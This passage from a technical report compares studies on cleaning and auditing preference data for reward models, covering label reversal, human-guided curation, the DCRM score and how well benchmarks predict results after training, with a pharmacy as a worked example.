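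The HH-RLHF result conflicts with PrefCleanBench, where reversing labels by reward gap lowered the average score on the same dataset from 6.001 to 5.248. The studies used different models and judges. Unlike the other study, PrefCleanBench also used the cleaned labels in the first round of fine-tuning, so its model learned to imitate the newly "chosen" responses before DPO began. If both responses in a pair were bad, reversing the label could harm the model in both stages.

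Xu and colleagues conclude that reversing labels corrected more of them than it made wrong. The higher win rate is consistent with that, but reversing labels also makes a dataset more uniform, which could help a model learn even if some minority labels were right.

They then treated the reversed labels as the truth in all their other experiments, which test a method where a language model labels the data and reward gaps determine which labels people should check. The method reached 89.6% accuracy on HH-RLHF with people labelling only 6% of the data. But the "human" labels came from a dataset that had already been edited to match a reward model's preferences. Reward models usually match about 70% of HH-RLHF's original labels, so much of that accuracy is probably due to the edited labels being easier to predict. The experiments show that a reward model can recover another reward model's version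 of human preferences with little labelling, which is less useful to the pharmacy than recovering its pharmacists' preferences.

### Curation with human guidance

Liu and colleagues provide the best evidence about reward models themselves. They collected 40 million public preference pairs and cleaned them in two stages. Trained annotators first checked a small set of labels, using search engines and AI tools but making the final decisions. Language models then labelled a larger set, using similar human-checked pairs as examples.

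The pipeline trained a reward model on these labels and tested it on the human-checked pairs. For each pair the model got wrong, the pipeline retrieved up to eight similar unlabelled pairs to label next. It also retrieved a few for pairs the model got right with low confidence. After eight rounds, the second stage applied the resulting reward models to tens of millions of pairs without further human work.

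Liu and colleagues trained reward models on several versions of an earlier, smaller collection to find out which parts mattered. The scores are averages over public benchmarks.

| Treatment of disputed pairs | At the start | After eight rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Kept with original labels | 70.0 | 72.2 |
| Removed, with human guidance | 71.0 | 79.0 |
| Reversed, with human guidance | 73.0 | 83.0 |
| Removed, without human guidance | 71.0 | 74.2 |
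| Reversed, without human guidance | 70.5 | 74.5 |

With human guidance, reversing the disputed pairs instead of discarding them added 4.0 points after the last round. Without guidance, reversal added 0.3, and in seven of the nine measurements it slightly lowered the score. These results are consistent with guidance making the flags more accurate.

The quality of the human checking also mattered. When annotators saw only the conversation and the two responses, their work raised the score from 71.0 to 71.4. Adding notes on the task and on what a good answer should contain raised it to 72.1, and the full procedure with search engines and AI tools raised it to 74.2. The first gain, 0.4 points, could be chance, because reward models trained on the three sets of pairs compared here had differed by up to 0.6 points before any checking. The pharmacy should therefore give its reviewers a drug reference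 and clear instructions before asking them to reread flagged pairs.

These experiments come closer than PrefCleanBench to testing prediction, because they measure a reward model's accuracy on separate benchmarks. But they show only that a whole procedure improves average accuracy, not that a particular kind of flagged pair would have caused a particular failure. The procedure was also far more than an audit, since fewer than 20 annotators worked on it over about nine months.

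### Comparing whole datasets

If audit scores predict failure, datasets with better scores should produce better reward models, but which reward model is better can depend on the benchmark. Liu and colleagues trained one reward model on each of 39 public datasets and tested each model on seven benchmarks. A different dataset came first on every benchmark. The table shows five of the datasets and five of the benchmarks. Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE) has separate tests for human preference and for objectively correct answers, and RM-Bench tests whether a model can ignore style.

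| Training data | RewardBench | RewardBench 2 | PPE, human preference | PPE, correctness | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 87.2 | 65.9 | 65.5 | 59.6 | 70.4 |
| UltraFeedback | 85.0 | 64.7 | 64.4 | 61.8 | 71.8 |
| HelpSteer2 | 83.7 | 56.8 | 61.5 | 55.9 | 66.3 |
| LMArena, 100,000 votes | 74.5 | 52.2 | 69.4 | 60.3 | 58.4 |
| HH-RLHF, harmlessness and red-teaming pairs | 51.3 | 31.3 | 41.9 | 49.2 | 56.3 |

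The model trained on the LMArena votes ranked first of all 39 on human preference but was one of the weaker ones on RewardBench. No single quality score could predict both results, so an auditor would have to say which use a prediction concerns, as with coverage.

Some of the differences are also too small to predict. The 12 best datasets have averages between 68.1 and 69.4, and several of them overlap. Combining all the datasets gave 68.9, lower than the best one alone, so adding more data does not remove the need to choose it well.

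One possible predictor is the share of labels that an independent reward model confirms. *When Data is the Algorithm* measured this share for five datasets, then trained language models on each with DPO and tested them on 14 benchmarks. TuluDPO, ORPO, UltraFeedback and HelpSteer all had shares between 70% and 80%, but their average scores with a Llama model ranged from 53.96 for TuluDPO to 50.44 for HelpSteer, barely above the model's 50.09 before DPO. The fifth dataset, which contains only code, had fewer disputed labels than the others but the lowest average, 50.16, although it did best on the coding tests.

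The order of the datasets also changed with the base model, although TuluDPO came first for all eight models tested. ORPO came second for three of them but last for SmolLM-3, a 3-billion-parameter model, which it left slightly worse than before training. TuluDPO's lead may not reflect cleaner labels, because the dataset is much larger than the others and contains a substantial part of UltraFeedback.

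The same study shows that filtering can create a new fault. Its first filter kept pairs with good prompts and labels that the reward model confirmed. For Llama, the filtered dataset slightly beat TuluDPO on average but did worse on instruction following, coding and one of the two mathematics tests. The filter had cut the share of information-seeking prompts by 20 percentage points and of reasoning prompts by 13. After the researchers put back 17,000 mathematics and coding pairs and 3,000 others, the dataset beat TuluDPO on all of these tests.

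A simple count of topics would have revealed the gap before training, which is encouraging for coverage audits. But the researchers examined the topics only after seeing the low scores, and they tested the repair on the same benchmarks, so this doesn't quite count as a successful prediction.

### A score that combines quality and distance

Huang and Goyal (2025), in *DCRM*, propose a measure designed to predict how much a language model will gain from a dataset. Their idea is that a good pair differs in quality and in little else. For a chosen response $y^+$ and a rejected response $y^-$, the distance-calibrated reward margin is

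$$\mathrm{DCRM}=\frac{\sigma(\Delta)-\tfrac12}{e+p+1}$$

Here $\Delta$ is the reward gap, and $e$ is the number of token insertions, deletions or replacements needed to turn one response into the other. $p$ is the absolute difference between the two responses' log-probabilities under the language model before training.

Suppose two of the pharmacy's answers have a reward gap of 0.8, an edit distance of 40 and a log-probability difference of 9. The score is $0.19/50=0.0038$. If the answers also differed in tone and layout, raising the edit distance to 390, the score would be one eighth as large. The model would have many more differences to learn from, most of them irrelevant.

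Huang and Goyal built several kinds of dataset from UltraFeedback's prompts, trained three small language models on them with DPO, and compared each dataset's average DCRM with the models' improvement on three chat benchmarks. The correlation was 0.59 for AlpacaEval, 0.49 for Arena-Hard and 0.20 for MT-Bench. Squaring these correlations suggests that DCRM explains about 35%, 24% and 4% of the variation in improvement.

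Much of this predictive value comes from the distances. On AlpacaEval, the edit distance alone had a correlation of −0.51 and the log-probability difference had one of −0.55, compared with 0.43 for the reward gap. An auditor could therefore get most of the predictive value without a reward model.

The correlations may also be inflated. Huang and Goyal selected eight of the 13 kinds of dataset using DCRM or parts of it, so some of the variation that DCRM explained came from using it to select the data. All the prompts also came from one source, so the results don't show whether DCRM could rank datasets with different prompts, such as HH-RLHF and HelpSteer2.

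A stronger test is to change a dataset's score and see whether the model trained on it improves. Huang and Goyal chose the pair with the highest DCRM from several responses to each prompt. For a 1-billion-parameter Llama model trained on responses from two other models, this raised the AlpacaEval win rate from 20.0% to 24.5%. Choosing the pair with the largest reward gap gave 21.7%, so taking distance into account helped. For Llama 2 trained on its own responses, the new pairs made almost no difference.

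Their most specific prediction came from counting words and symbols. In one dataset, the chosen response always came from a stronger model, Gemma-2-9B, and the rejected one from a weaker model, Mistral-7B. Gemma's answers contained more emojis and bold text. After Llama 2 trained on these pairs, five of the ten tokens whose frequency rose most in its answers were emojis, and its win rate, uncorrected for length, fell from 10.4% to 9.0%. A count made before training would have revealed the extra emojis. This is one case, and it involves a language model trained with DPO rather than a reward model, but it suggests that an audit can more easily predict which habit a model will pick up than how well it will do overall.

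### From benchmark accuracy to results after training

Even if a developer could perfectly predict a reward model's benchmark accuracy, they might not be able to predict how a language model trained against that reward model will behave, because training can move the language model towards answers unlike any in the benchmark.

For Preference Proxy Evaluations (2024), Frick and colleagues trained language models using different reward models and had people compare the results on Chatbot Arena, to find out which reward-model tests correlated with better language models. Liu and colleagues cite this work among several studies that found weak or even inverse correlations between RewardBench scores and later results. In their own comparison of 31 public reward models, those scoring over 90 on RewardBench did not consistently do better on newer benchmarks than those scoring about 80.

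Liu and colleagues also trained two language models, Llama and Qwen, by reinforcement learning with four of their reward models, two old and two new. Before this training, Llama averaged 33.2 and Qwen 40.0 across four tests of chat and instruction following.

| Reward model | RewardBench | Average of seven benchmarks | Llama after training | Qwen after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old, Llama 8B | 93.1 | 69.1 | 31.6 | 45.9 |
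| Old, Gemma 27B | 94.3 | 71.2 | 34.4 | 49.0 |
| New, Qwen 4B | 93.4 | 77.8 | 38.2 | 50.2 |
| New, Llama 8B | 96.4 | 85.8 | 40.9 | 52.3 |

Ranking the four reward models by their average score on seven benchmarks matched the order of their results with both language models. Ranking them by RewardBench alone put the new 4-billion-parameter model below the old 27-billion-parameter one, although the new model led to better results. This supports testing a reward model on several benchmarks, but the evidence covers only four models from one developer. A random order would match one time in 24, and the two language models aren't independent tests.

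The old 8-billion-parameter reward model scored 93.1% on RewardBench. Reinforcement learning with it made Llama worse but raised Qwen's score by 5.9 points. The reward model's training data and benchmark scores were the same in both cases, so a developer could not have used either to predict which result to expect.
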